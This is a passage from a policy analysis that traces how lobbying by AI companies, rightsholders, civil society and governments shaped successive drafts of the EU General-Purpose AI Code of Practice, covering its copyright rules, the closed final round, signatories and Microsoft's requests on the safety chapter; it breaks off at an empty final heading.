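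The chairs also left the robots.txt rule unqualified and kept "best efforts" for other opt-out signals, although a change to "reasonable efforts" would have helped providers most on opt-outs. They applied "reasonable efforts" to pirate sites and memorisation, but the paper mentions neither. The claim that Google's request put the phrase into the Code is therefore unsupported.

A less noticed request in the paper matches the changes between drafts more closely. Google wanted the Code to exclude "extraterritorial effects", meaning that EU copyright rules should not apply to training outside the EU. The second draft had repeated a recital of the AI Act under which the copyright duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the training takes place. The chairs left this out of the copyright section of the March draft. Google plausibly contributed to the omission, although the chairs shortened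 all the copyright recitals in that draft. The Act's own recital still applies.

Other companies objected in more general terms. In a confidential paper quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". That complaint is too broad to match to any one rule.

### Datasets from other companies

AI companies crawl the web, but they also buy datasets or download free ones, and the people who assembled these may have ignored opt-outs. The first draft would have required a company to check for this before signing a contract for a dataset.

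BSA (2024), a software industry association, wanted the chairs to limit copyright duties to training data under the provider's control. COMMUNIA, whose concern was narrower, pointed out on the European Commission's feedback form that providers cannot pass copyright duties on to the suppliers of open datasets. It asked the chairs to exempt freely licensed datasets unless a company had individually negotiated a contract for their use.

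The chairs did not respond directly to either request. In December they made the duty more detailed and set different checks for private and public datasets. For a private dataset, a company would ask the seller for assurances about copyright and check whether they were plausible. For a public one, it would read the description and examine random samples. COMMUNIA welcomed the distinction and may have prompted it, but other stakeholders may also have raised the same problem.

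In March the chairs reduced the duty to a single check of whether the crawlers that collected the data had followed robots.txt. A company could look for this information on the supplier's website. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a law firm's comparison of the two drafts, lists the narrower duty among the main changes. The change fits Google's complaint about unclear due diligence, so Google plausibly contributed here too.

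The rule was then deleted. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the chair told the last plenary session he was considering dropping it because all categories of stakeholders had criticised it. This second-hand account is good evidence that criticism caused the deletion, but not that providers alone caused it.

But the critics wanted different things. Companies thought the duty went too far. Open Future, a member of COMMUNIA, thought the Code was too narrow because it treated opt-outs mainly as a matter of web crawling. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI* (2025) explains that, for Open Future, the important question was whether a company trained a model on a work, however it had obtained the work. Deleting the rule satisfied the companies' objection but made Open Future's problem worse.

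The final text states that copyright law still applies to material that third parties have scraped. A company can therefore still be sued for training on a dataset that contains infringing material, but the Code no longer requires it to check the dataset first.

### Robots.txt and other opt-out signals

Rightsholders and civil society groups objected to the special status of robots.txt from the start. COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) describes their criticism at the November meeting and explains the main weaknesses:

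- Only a website's operator can edit the file, so a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site cannot use it.
- It is of little use for music and films, which people mostly get through platforms and not from the open web.
- It addresses crawlers by name. An operator cannot refuse AI training as such, and may not know which crawlers exist.

COMMUNIA therefore asked the chairs to merge the two rules on opt-outs and apply "the same standard of commitment" to every appropriate machine-readable signal. The chairs declined. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports the chair's argument that companies could fully commit only to robots.txt because it was the only technical solution in large-scale use.

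By March the chairs were making this argument in more legal terms, saying that the Code could require full compliance only with signals based on an international standard. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) rejects this because the copyright directive requires only that a reservation be machine-readable. Slaughter and May made the related point that the directive's duty to respect opt-outs is absolute, so a company could make its "best efforts", comply with the Code and still break the law.

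The chairs removed "best efforts" from the final text. Companies now commit to comply with other signals as firmly as with robots.txt. COMMUNIA had requested this in November 2024. It wrote that the experts had "finally answered our calls" and noted that rightsholders had wanted the same.

However, the promise covers only some signals. A signal qualifies if an international or European standards body has adopted it. Otherwise it must be state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in EU-level talks that include AI providers. If a group of publishers invents its own metadata tag, AI companies can ignore it without breaching the Code until it meets one of these tests, though ignoring it may still violate copyright law.

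The chairs also added a condition to the rule on robots.txt. Under the third draft, companies would have had to follow any later version of the standard. Now they need to follow a new version only if the body that maintains it shows that AI companies and website operators can implement it. This change helps providers. Microsoft had made a request about robots.txt in April 2025.

The evidence that COMMUNIA and the rightsholders brought about the firmer promise is stronger than for most changes to the Code. They asked for it early and repeatedly, the new wording follows their request, and Google had wanted the opposite. The chairs had defended a different position through three drafts, so their original judgement cannot explain the change. But the Commission's lawyers reviewed the chapter before publication and could have noticed the same conflict with the directive that Slaughter and May noticed,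 so the influence of COMMUNIA and the rightsholders is plausible but not well supported.

### Pirate sites and paywalls

Under the first draft, companies were to take reasonable measures to avoid crawling pirate sites, for example by excluding those on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. COMMUNIA asked the chairs to delete the reference to the list. Commission staff compile the list from stakeholders' reports, and nobody has to prove that a listed site broke the law.

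The chairs deleted the reference to the Watch List in December, and in March they narrowed the rule to sites that courts or public authorities in the EU or its close partner countries had recognised as pirate sites. COMMUNIA plausibly contributed to both changes, since its main objection had been that the Watch List contained no legal findings. AI companies benefited too, because a definite list is easier to follow than a general duty to avoid piracy.

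Rättighetsalliansen (Rights Alliance), a Swedish group that fights piracy on behalf of rightsholders, warned in its *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025) that companies could scrape every pirate site that no court or authority had dealt with yet. The group argued that because court cases take so long, this would give companies access to essentially all books, films and music.

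The final text addresses only part of this. Companies now commit to exclude the recognised sites instead of making "reasonable efforts" to do so. The chairs also removed the condition that a site must have "no substantial legitimate uses", so hosting some legal material no longer exempts a site. But the rule still does not cover a new pirate library until a court or authority recognises it.

At the January 2025 meeting, rightsholders complained that the lawful access rule's standard of "reasonable and proportionate efforts" fell short of the directive, which makes lawful access a condition of the exception. Others feared that the wording would restrict the exception by making companies prove more than the directive required. In March, the chairs replaced that wording with a ban on circumventing paywalls and similar barriers. The two objections explain the change about equally well.

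### What models produce

Models sometimes reproduce song lyrics or news articles from their training data almost word for word. In the first draft, the chairs encouraged companies to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. They also encouraged companies to make business customers promise to prevent output "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works.

Providers and civil society groups both opposed the promise from customers at the November meeting. They argued that the AI Act required only a copyright policy from model providers and did not cover their customers' products. COMMUNIA added that customers would have to install filters, which could block parodies and quotations that the law allows. The chairs dropped the promise in December. There is good evidence that the joint opposition caused this, so neither group can claim sole credit. COMMUNIA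 reported the objections before the change, and the chairs removed the element that both groups had attacked.

The second draft included a duty to prevent overfitting. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), large providers called the term too vague and said that models needed some overfitting to work properly. In March the chairs replaced the duty with a weaker one, to make "reasonable efforts" to stop a model from memorising works so thoroughly that it "repeatedly" infringed copyright. The law firm Taylor Wessing called this a "welcome relief". Providers plausibly contributed to the change, as did COMMUNIA, which had wanted the overfitting rule removed.

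The chairs also dropped the term "memorisation". The chair told the last plenary session that it was a technical term with no legal definition. The final text requires safeguards to prevent models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". A single such output now falls under the rule, because the text no longer includes the word "repeatedly". The words "in an infringing manner" also address COMMUNIA's complaint that similar output is not always illegal.

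Developers of open-source models got an exception. The second draft required every company to ban infringing uses in its terms, which COMMUNIA considered incompatible with open-source licences. The third draft exempted open-source models from this requirement. In the final text, their developers only have to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

### Complaints and public information

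The duty to accept complaints grew stronger from draft to draft, but it came to cover fewer kinds of complaint. Under the second draft, rightsholders could complain that a company had used their works without authorisation. Since March, they have been able to complain only that a company has not followed the copyright part of the Code.

Together with the deletion of the dataset rule, this leaves a gap. Suppose a photographer finds her pictures in a dataset that an AI company downloaded from a third party. She could have complained to the company about their use under the second draft. Under the final text, the company probably hasn't broken any commitment in the Code, so she couldn't complain under it and would have to rely on copyright law.

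Rights Alliance also complained that companies no longer had to provide a single contact point for direct and swift communication. It was mistaken about the earlier drafts, because the first had only "encouraged" this. In July, the chairs strengthened the rules on handling complaints. Companies must now act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one from the same rightsholder.

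The second draft would have made companies publish a summary of their copyright policy and explain how they complied with opt-outs. In March the chairs only encouraged companies to publish the summary, and let them choose how to inform rightsholders about opt-outs. Taylor Wessing thought it made sense to drop the summary requirement because the AI Act does not require companies to publish their copyright policy. COMMUNIA took the changes as a sign that AI companies opposed disclosure, and wrote that the Code could go only as far as those companies were willing to sign.

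In the final text, companies commit to make information about their crawlers public and to notify rightsholders automatically of updates. COMMUNIA's later statement that the text left behind "all public disclosure commitments" is therefore wrong about opt-outs, though it is right about the policy summary, which remains optional.

The chairs had already weakened two smaller rules in December. Companies that run search engines were only encouraged, no longer required, to ensure that opting out of AI training did not hurt a website's place in search results. Companies also no longer had to join talks on new opt-out standards when the Commission invited them. The first change suited Google, but Google is not known to have asked for it. COMMUNIA had criticised the original rule because crawlers can serve several purposes.

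### What rightsholders recovered in the last round

Both sides criticized the third draft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* that several technology lobby groups still had concerns. The think tank Bruegel called the draft "unnecessarily restrictive on copyright" in *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025).

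Rightsholders were angrier. Two days before comments closed, a coalition including the record companies' association IFPI called the draft "completely unacceptable", according to Music Business Worldwide's *European Union's latest draft AI Code of Practice renders copyright 'meaningless'*. Fortune (2025) reported their complaint that AI companies would no longer have to be transparent about how they respected opt-outs. *From bad to worse*, by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, called the draft a "serious regression" from the second.

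Yet rightsholders had not liked the second draft either. In January, 15 of their organisations issued a warning about it, according to *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025). *The crisis of digital sovereignty* (Hornschuh, 2025), written for the German Authors' Rights Initiative, said the draft showed no sign of rightsholders' input. Rightsholders came to prefer the second draft only after they had seen the third, so the strength of a group's protest is a poor measure of how much it had lost.

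The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the Code's procedures "flawed" and favourable to the AI industry. It does not ask for changes to any particular rule, so it cannot be matched with the chairs' later edits.

The final text partly met the protesters' demands. The law firm Freshfields concluded in *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) that it "significantly raises the bar" compared with the third draft. This is true of most of the chapter, but the firm's list of changes omits the deletion of the dataset rule. The comparison with the first draft is also less favourable to rightsholders.

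| Rule | Final text compared with the third draft | Final text compared with the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets from others | Deleted | Deleted |
| Robots.txt | Slightly looser for future versions | About the same |
| Other opt-out signals | Firmer | Firmer, but for fewer signals |
| Pirate sites | Firmer | Firmer, but for fewer sites |
| Lawful access | Slightly clearer | Narrower |
| Infringing output | Firmer | Firmer for models, with nothing on customers' promises |
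| Complaints | Firmer | Firmer, but on a narrower subject |
| Information on opt-outs | Firmer | About the same |

Rightsholders' protests plausibly explain the firmer rules. They reached the AI Office in time to influence the draft, and the chairs strengthened the rules on opt-outs, pirate sites, complaints and transparency that rightsholders had criticised. Lobbying by AI companies cannot explain these changes, which added to the companies' duties. The chairs or the Commission may also have wanted to bring the chapter closer to copyright law, which would have produced many of the same edits.

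COMMUNIA still called the firmer text's treatment of transparency a "missed opportunity", and xAI signed only the safety chapter and so did not accept the copyright rules.

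## What did governments and the closed final round change?

The chairs made the last changes to the Code between 30 March and 10 July 2025, without publishing a draft. During that time, model providers saw at least part of the text before most other participants, the US government urged the Commission not to adopt it, and several EU governments wanted to delay the AI Act. This pressure probably affected the Code's timing and how strictly the Commission promised to enforce it. No known document links a particular clause to a government's request.

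| Date in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Written comments on the third draft close | Official timetable |
| April | The US Mission to the EU writes to the Commission and several governments | News reports; the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter |
| 2 May | The AI Act's deadline for the Code passes | Text of the Act |
| 6 June | EU digital ministers discuss pausing parts of the Act | Public session |
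| By 24 June | Model providers receive a revised text on systemic risk | News report |
| 25 and 27 June | The copyright co-chair discusses the "final version" with three governments | The co-chair's list of meetings |
| 2 July | Date set for showing the final version to providers | News report |
| 3 July | Participants get an overview at the closing plenary | Account co-written by a participant |
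| 10 July | The Commission publishes the Code | Official announcement |

### Why the Code was late

Officials and journalists gave several reasons for the delay. An AI Office official quoted in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) blamed requests to keep the consultations open longer. The period for written comments on the third draft had already closed, so any extra time probably went into meetings.

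Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, announced on 12 May that the Code would appear in July. *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July* (Newman, 2025) attributed the delay to efforts to align the Code with the Commission's guidelines and to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. The copyright co-chair's university mainly blamed the need to clear every draft with the Commission's hierarchy.

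These explanations are compatible, since senior officials who had to clear the text probably also worried about Washington and about which companies would sign.

Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk (2025) wrote in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* that the chairs and the AI Office had spent two months of extra time trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible". Uuk was well placed to know because his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, took part in the process. But he and Caroli, a former adviser to the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei, were arguing against any further delay, which gave them a reason to stress how much companies had already received.

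Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, reported on 10 June that the Commission was also holding bilateral talks with leading companies to secure their support, although the companies had still not seen the copyright rules.

Groups other than companies also had access in this period, at least on copyright. Peukert's list of meetings, which Goethe University publishes, includes OpenAI in April and Alibaba in May, but also the German press agency dpa and an association of scientific publishers. On 4 June he discussed the Code's territorial scope with the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Google had raised the same subject in February, so it was evidently still under discussion.

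### Who saw the text before publication?

Nemitz and Oueslati alleged on 30 June that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. News reports confirm part of this. *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 24 June that AI companies had received a new draft of the rules on systemic risk. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were invited to see the final version on 2 July.

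Other participants received less. Caroli and Uuk mention only an overview of the final text at the closing plenary on 3 July. Working-group experts told Torchio and Goodgeri that the Commission had become much less transparent around the time of the third draft.

There is therefore good evidence that providers had an early look, but not that only US companies did. Bertuzzi described the recipients as companies developing general-purpose models, without limiting them to one country, and members of the European Parliament later complained that "most providers" had reportedly received the full text. The word "reportedly" suggests that they may have relied on the same news stories, so their complaint adds little independent evidence.

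Before publication, Peukert also discussed the "final version" with the German government on 25 June and with the Italian and Finnish governments on 27 June. The list does not record what they wanted or whether he changed anything afterwards.

According to Bertuzzi's description of the June draft, the chairs had already broadened the types of risk by 24 June to include fundamental rights and democratic processes. They had also kept outside evaluators but set conditions under which companies could use internal teams instead. Fundamental rights and outside evaluation both remained in the final text, so companies that disliked them did not get them removed after seeing the draft.

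The date also fits the claim that lawmakers helped bring fundamental rights back. Benifei told Fortune (2025) that he and other former negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on 25 March, the day they sent their protest letter. His impression was that the experts had considered their objections and that there was room for improvement. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, also acknowledged the letter publicly. At least one chair therefore knew of the lawmakers' objections before the final round, although civil society groups were raising similar ones.

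The chairs or the Commission made further changes after June. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see final iteration of EU code of practice* that there were some final edits, with mixed results on copyright. According to IAPP, the members of Parliament complained about the last-minute removal of text on public transparency and about weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk. The June draft does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether these changes came before or after companies read it.

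### What the US government asked for

The US Mission's letter is not public either. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) relied on people familiar with it. The Mission reportedly called the Code excessively burdensome, opposed adopting it in its current form, and offered EU officials access to American technology experts. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) also reported that the Mission opposed adopting the current text.

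A later version of the first story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), added one source's claim that the Mission wanted the EU to pause the phasing-in of the whole AI Act unless it addressed American concerns. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported that the Mission had insisted on the Code's withdrawal, but it cited Bloomberg, whose account was narrower.

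The US government did not get its main demands. The Commission published the Code, and the duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025 as planned. The letter plausibly contributed to the delay, since Newman mentioned American pressure as part of the background. Nobody has published the Mission's detailed complaints, so the letter's effect on the wording is unknown and no particular cut can be attributed to Washington.

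American pressure began before the third draft. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European countries against "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". Benifei thought such pressure might partly explain the third draft's weaker list of risks, but this was his opinion of the political climate, and he did not describe an instruction to the chairs.

In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the new US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration understood what the company was experiencing. This is good evidence that Meta meant to influence the EU through the US government, but it does not prove that the Mission wrote its letter at Meta's request.

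The AI Office official whom Kroet interviewed saw no change in how US companies engaged with the Code after Trump took office, and called the companies "very proactive". The official had reason to sound reassuring while the Commission was still seeking signatures, but the statement is also compatible with Kaplan's, since a company could keep negotiating with the chairs while asking its government to complain.

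### What EU governments wanted

EU governments' best-documented request was for more time. At the ministers' meeting on 6 June, Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to postpone parts of the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. The trade news site PYMNTS reported that at least some ministers welcomed the idea. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* later reported that Denmark and the Czech Republic also supported a pause.

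However, most of this debate was about other parts of the Act. Virkkunen told the ministers that a partial pause was possible if technical standards and official guidance were not ready in time, according to LexisNexis' *EU to finalise GPAI Code of Practice July 2025* (2025). In an interview for Jahangir's *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (2025), Bertuzzi expected a delay of about a year for high-risk AI systems, which the Code does not cover.

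The Code was at most one reason the Commission considered pausing the AI Act's application. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission eyes pausing AI Act's entry into application*, listed the controversy over the Code alongside industry pushback and late standards. Torchio and Goodgeri later wrote that the Commission had contemplated a pause only if there were problems with standards. Their account is closer to what Virkkunen said in public, but officials may have discussed more in private.

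Technology associations tried to reach the chairs through governments. In April, groups including Bitkom from Germany, Numeum from France and NLdigital from the Netherlands signed *A CoP that works for Europe* (2025), in which they offered support to member states in the AI Board and called for immediate action to keep the Code proportionate. The Board was a sensible target because it would help assess whether the finished Code was adequate. Its representatives were also due to have their own workshop with the chairs, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

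On 3 July, a week before publication, a Commission spokesperson said the Board was discussing when to implement the Code and considering the end of 2025. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) linked this to calls for delay from Google, Meta, Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several unnamed EU governments.

Governments may also have asked for changes to the text in these meetings, but neither Peukert's list nor the reports about ministers contain a French, German or Polish request for a specific clause. The claim that member states changed particular provisions in the last round is therefore unsupported, though they plausibly contributed to the more gradual start.

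### Why a threat not to sign was worth so much

The Commission had its own reasons for needing companies to sign. After the Paris summit, it increasingly presented simpler rules as a way to make Europe more competitive. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had already criticised "onerous" technology rules, including the AI Act, in an influential report. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes him as one of several policymakers calling for simplification. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission was under pressure to show that the Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures were the best way to show this.

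This gave companies leverage even when they did not ask for specific wording, because the chairs might soften a duty just to avoid a company refusing to sign. A public threat to stay out made such softening more likely, since the chairs could not know which clause would change the company's mind.

Refusing to sign also had a disadvantage, since a company outside the Code had to prove its compliance by other means. The size of that disadvantage depended partly on what its competitors did. If only one company refused, the others' signatures would still make the Code the usual standard, and that company would stand out. If most refused, the Commission would have a code that hardly anyone used. A threat to refuse was therefore strongest when several companies made it together.

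Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could make the Code generally valid without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter version. But this required an implementing act, adopted through a procedure involving member states, some of which wanted more time. Since the duties were set to apply on 2 August, this option was probably less attractive than Nemitz and Oueslati suggested.

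Besides softer wording, the Commission could also offer companies a grace period. Bertuzzi said in the interview that it first suggested this in private meetings with model providers and acknowledged it only after press reports. On 4 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier still told reporters that there was "no grace period", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He was referring to the Act's legal deadlines, so his statement did not strictly rule out gentler treatment of companies that signed.

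The Commission then promised signatories a year of leniency in applying the Code. This makes the signatures harder to interpret, because some companies may have signed for the leniency rather than because the chairs had changed a clause.

### Who signed, and what does it suggest?

The European Commission lists 28 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba, which had discussed the third draft with Peukert in May, is not on the list.

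Google's decision shows that a company may sign even if its public objections are not met. In February, a Google executive had complained that the rules on copyright and outside testing of models went too far. The final text still contained both sets of rules, and the copyright rules were in several respects firmer than in March. Google signed anyway, although its executive Kent Walker warned that the Code risked slowing AI development in Europe.

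Mistral's position changed even faster. On 3 July, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and 45 other business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the rules, including those for general-purpose models. Within days of the Code's publication, Mistral announced that it would sign. The company may have wanted a pause but still preferred the Code to the alternatives once the Commission refused one.

Meta's case is less clear. Kaplan called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" in February, when the second draft was current. The chairs then removed the KPIs, cut several reporting duties and reduced the number of commitments. Meta still refused to sign on 18 July, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication* (2025), and Kaplan again criticised the Code for "over-reach". Either the changes were too small for Meta, or no version acceptable to the Commission would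 have satisfied it. Nemitz and Oueslati favoured the second explanation, because Meta had announced its refusal months before the text was final.

xAI accepted the chapter with by far the most commitments and rejected the two shorter ones, so the safety rules were evidently not what kept it from signing the whole Code. Its choice was also unusual under the AI Act. Article 56 lets providers of models *without* systemic risk limit themselves to the duties in Article 53, which the transparency and copyright chapters cover. xAI did the reverse.

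The Commission accepted partial signing, although one of its officials had told Kroet in May that it was not yet an option. Bertuzzi had described it as the Commission's last resort, because it could lead every major provider to opt out of the copyright chapter. xAI was the only company on the Commission's list of signatories that signed only part of the code.

These decisions suggest that the final text was closer to what most large providers could accept than their complaints implied. Caroli and Uuk pointed out that many of these providers already followed the Seoul commitments. At the time of the Paris summit, before the third draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched industry best practice.

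No one can yet tell how many companies would have signed the third draft, or even the second. The need for signatures plausibly explains why the chairs reduced the companies' workload in general. It explains any single clause much less well, unless a company is known to have made signing conditional on that clause.

### Did the last revision cut substance or repetition?

The chairs reduced the commitments on systemic risk from 16 to 10 in the last round. They merged two of the third draft's commitments into one and moved five others elsewhere or dropped them.

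| Separate commitment in the third draft | Place in the final text | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | Part of the rules on safety frameworks | Less repetition |
| Notify the AI Office of models with systemic risk | Left mainly to the AI Act, which already requires it | Less repetition |
| Keep documentation; publish information (two commitments) | One commitment | Longer record-keeping, but weaker publication rules |
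| Assess whether the framework is adequate | Part of the framework's regular review | No separate assessment of unfinished models |
| Obtain external assessments | Part of the rules on evaluating models | Narrower task for outside evaluators |
| Do not retaliate against workers | An example of a healthy risk culture | Weaker protection |

Two of the revision's changes mainly removed overlaps, but the others also weakened at least one duty. The revision also made additions that the number of headings doesn't reflect, such as six-monthly updates for the most capable models and a wider duty to consider fundamental rights.

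This mixed result helps explain why people described the revision so differently. Benifei told IAPP that model providers had obtained "important concessions". CCIA Europe's Boniface de Champris agreed that the chairs had streamlined the safety rules, but still found the Code too prescriptive and thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse. Both had reasons to present the result as they did, since Benifei wanted companies to have no excuse for ignoring the Code and de Champris wanted more time for his members.

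Torchio and Goodgeri also saw significant concessions in the last few months, but welcomed the end of separate tiers of systemic risk. That change was smaller than they suggested, because the final text still singles out four mandatory risks.

In its opinion of 1 August, the Commission found the simplified Code adequate without KPIs for the time being, because companies were at an early stage and differed in capacity. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that the Commission also encouraged participants to consider developing some later. This makes it less likely that the Commission had wanted the KPIs removed permanently.

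The search for signatures also probably explains only some of the changes. In the same weeks that the chairs shortened the safety chapter, they made several copyright rules firmer, although Google, Meta and other companies had complained about copyright for months. The chairs would have had little reason to do that if they had only wanted companies to sign.

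## Whose written requests on the third draft were granted?

Microsoft made 16 specific requests on the third draft. The chairs granted three in full, granted seven in part and refused six. No comparable count exists for consumer or safety groups, because the consumer organisation BEUC summarised its feedback under two broad headings and no AI safety organisation appears to have published an itemised list. Such counts measure how far the outcome matched a group's requests, not whether the group influenced it.

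Microsoft's requests are in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the five-page paper it sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The deadline for written comments to the chairs had passed nine days earlier, but Microsoft proposed amendments to individual measures in the paper, so it probably repeats much of what the company had already told the AI Office.

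### Microsoft's 16 requests

In the table, "granted" means the final text does at least what Microsoft asked, "partly" means it meets some of the request, and "refused" means the chairs kept the substance of the rule. Unless the table names another part of the Code, the measures and appendices are in the final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts.

| What Microsoft wanted | Result | Where the final text settles it |
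|---|---|---|
| Describe the effects of an unusual architecture, not how it departs from standard designs | Partly | Model Documentation Form; Measure 10.1 |
| Give ranges for the amount of training data | Partly | Model Documentation Form |
| Leave out how the provider makes synthetic data | Refused | Model Documentation Form |
| Leave out the computation used to run the model | Refused | Model Documentation Form |
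| Say less about harmful and personal data in the training material | Partly | Model Documentation Form |
| Change which opt-out signals crawlers must follow | Partly | Copyright chapter, Measure 1.3 |
| Simplify the safety rules and merge overlapping commitments | Granted | 10 commitments instead of 16 |
| Make external assessment optional | Refused | Appendix 3.5; Measure 3.5 |
| Put less emphasis on giving outside experts deep access to models | Refused | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 |
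| Remove the separate assessment of unfinished models | Granted | Measures 1.1 and 1.3, which cover only the framework |
| Remove fixed qualifications for evaluators | Partly | Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 |
| Make it optional to consider the products built on a model | Refused | Appendix 3.2; Measure 3.5 |
| Take manipulation off the mandatory list | Refused | Appendix 1.4 |
| Let companies choose how to monitor a model after release | Partly | Measure 3.5 |
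| Test only in languages the company claims to support | Granted | No rule on languages |
| End the reporting of near misses | Partly | Measure 9.2 |

Some of these grades are debatable. Microsoft named four commitments that the chairs could merge, and at least two of them, on analysing risks and on safety mitigations, still have their own headings. The request counts as granted because Microsoft gave the four only as examples and the total number of commitments fell by more than a third.

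The request on opt-outs is harder to grade because its wording is ambiguous. Microsoft asked the chairs to remove "limitations" on how rightsholders express an opt-out "to the robots.txt exclusion protocol" and other standards. This could mean that only robots.txt and later standards should count, or that the Code should not be limited to them, and the detailed half of the paper does not return to the subject. In the final text, companies firmly commit to following other signals besides robots.txt, but only those that pass certain tests, which meets part of the request on either reading.

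As a fallback on external assessment, Microsoft proposed that the Code encourage outside testing when a model adds risk, the company lacks the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors are available. The final Code has exemptions for "similarly safe" models and for companies that search for qualified assessors but find none. These resemble the first and third conditions, but the third draft already contained both exemptions. The final Code did not adopt the second condition, so a company with excellent internal testers still needs outside ones. WITNESS (2025) had objected to exempting companies on the basis of their own expertise, so this outcome was a success for WITNESS.

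### Near misses, languages and qualifications

A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Microsoft objected to tracking, documenting and reporting near misses because the category was unclear and the AI Act covers only actual incidents.

The final text does not require a separate report on each near miss. If criminals use a model to plan an attack on a power grid but the grid operator stops them in time, the model's provider need not report this as a serious incident. If a similar attack later succeeds, the provider's report must include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses. A near miss may also require the provider to reassess its safety framework or update its report on the model, and the AI Office would receive the updated report.

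Microsoft also wanted to limit mandatory reporting to *confirmed* incidents, but the chairs did not agree. Companies must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that their model caused the harm. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The chairs explained in a recital that companies must collect information before anything goes wrong because the relevant data may be scattered or overwritten by the time they hear of an incident.

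Microsoft got more than it asked for on languages. It understood the third draft to expect tests of multilingual models in all major European languages, and argued that companies lacked the tools to measure systemic risks on a large scale in languages other than English. It proposed limiting the tests to languages that a provider claims to support. The final chapter contains no rule on languages. Companies must still test a model under conditions that match its expected use, so the AI Office could argue that a model meant for Polish customers needs tests in Polish. But a company could also take the lack of a rule as permission to test mainly in English, and safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages.

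Microsoft disputed the qualifications for who counts as a competent evaluator. It thought criteria such as a PhD favoured one type of assessor without evidence that people who met them did the job better. It also pointed out that in a large company, researchers may design a test and security engineers may run it.

The final text keeps a list of qualifications but calls them "indicative". They include a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having developed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years of work in a relevant field. An experienced engineer without a degree can therefore qualify. The team as a whole must still combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team evaluating biological weapons risk would need someone who understands biology. Outside evaluators must also have significant expertise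 in the risk and experience with model evaluations, but they do not need a particular degree.

### Where does a model end and a product begin?

Microsoft based several of its requests on the argument that the Code should cover only what a company can assess in the model itself, because the Act regulates finished AI systems separately. It argued that manipulation depends mostly on how someone builds a model into a product, for example by adding features that make it more engaging.

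The chairs accepted the principle that the safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to AI systems, which a recital confirms, but they rejected most of its consequences. Companies must test a model with tools and software similar to those it will have in planned products. A company that uses its model in its own products must also monitor it there. Microsoft got some flexibility on monitoring, since the code now lists watching for breaches of a model's terms of use as one of eleven examples of suitable methods.

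Civil society groups had disputed the line between models and products from the other side. Their *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* argued that other safety frameworks link fundamental-rights risks to how developers train, set up and fine-tune a model. If that is right, many of these risks arise in the model, so even a rule limited to models would have to cover them. For example, a hiring tool may be biased because of how its underlying model was trained.

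### What consumer and safety groups got

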